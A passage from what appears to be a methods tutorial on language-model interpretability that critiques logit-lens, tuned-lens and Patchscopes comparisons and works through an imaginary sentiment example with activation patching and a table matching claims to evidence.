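| The lens agrees with Patchscopes | 75.6% of steps at middle depth | Depends on how often each method finds a commitment |

In the last check, Patchscopes alone found a commitment on 24.4% of steps, the logit lens alone found one on 0.0%, and the two methods agreed on the other 75.6%. The researchers conclude that the lens is conservative, since it almost never found a commitment that Patchscopes missed. But a lens that never found any commitment would produce the same three figures if Patchscopes also found nothing on those 75.6% of steps. This is a concern at middle depth, because the same paper reports that the answer's probability often rises sharply only near the end of the network. The number of steps where both methods found a commitment would show whether the lens was detecting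 any.

The researchers also call their alignment scores lower bounds, which doesn't follow. If a model has committed but neither the lens nor the text shows it, the step counts as aligned. A lens that misses commitments can therefore make alignment look higher than it is.

They also compared the logit lens with a tuned lens, and the two agreed on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This agreement, too, could be high because both lenses rarely found a commitment.

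Chlenski and colleagues made a similar comparison on 100 held-out prompts with 569 segments and saw no sign that the choice of lens changed their results. They call the comparison exploratory because they trained each lens only once and tested few layers. Their tuned lenses started training as exact copies of the logit lens, so too little training would by itself make the two lenses give similar results.

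### A patch

The researcher finally tests whether the model's answer is settled by layer 18. For each length-matched pair, the researcher takes the hidden state at the end of the positive prompt and patches it into the same layer and position in the negative one. At layer 18, this changes the model's answer to "positive" in 12% of pairs. Patching in a state from another negative review does so in 3%, which shows how often patching alone changes the answer. At layer 24, patching in the state from the positive prompt changes the answer in 88% of pairs.

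If the answer had been determined at this position by layer 18, the patch should usually have transferred it. Instead, later layers mostly recover the right answer from the rest of the prompt. The answer could be determined at another position, such as the end of the review, but the original reading came from this one.

To test the decoded content, the researcher also patches only the direction that separates "positive" from "negative". At layer 18, this changes 4% of answers, compared with 3% for a random direction of the same size. This gives no evidence that the model uses the tone the lens decodes there, though the lens's direction may be slightly wrong.

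Li, Yang and colleagues also tested their readings by removing the answer token's direction from hidden states and recording how often the model's answer changed between right and wrong. The largest effect was a change on 11 of 20 questions (55%). However, they tried four removal strengths and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. A strength of 1 removes the component along that direction, but a strength of 10 replaces it with −9 times its original value. Some of the resulting texts broke down into repeated fragments of the answer. Comparing the effect at strength 1 with the effect of removing a random direction would give better evidence of whether the model was using the answer.

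### Matching the claim to the evidence

Layer 24 has done better than layer 18 in every test that included both. But the researcher noticed layer 24 only during the investigation, so the claims about it need to be confirmed on new templates.

| Claim | Evidence required | Result in the imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" often ranks first for positive reviews at layer 18 | The readings alone | True for 80% |
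| The reading depends on the review | Blank and negative reviews, matched lengths, resampling of whole templates | Supported on average: 68%, against 50% for guessing |
| The trained layers contribute to this | Networks with random layers | Supported: p is about 0.01 |
| The state holds more than the tone of the words | Cases where the model and a text-only predictor disagree | No evidence at layer 18, good evidence at layer 24 |
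| The state holds the answer to the task | Swapped labels that the model demonstrably follows | Not at layer 18, but usually at layer 24 |
| The model uses the decoded content | A patch along the decoded direction, with a random direction for comparison | No evidence at layer 18, untested at layer 24 |
| The model has decided | A patch of the whole state that carries the answer with it | Not at layer 18 in this position, but usually at layer 24 |
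| The model has decided about this particular review | The same patch on this review, repeated with several partner reviews | Untested |
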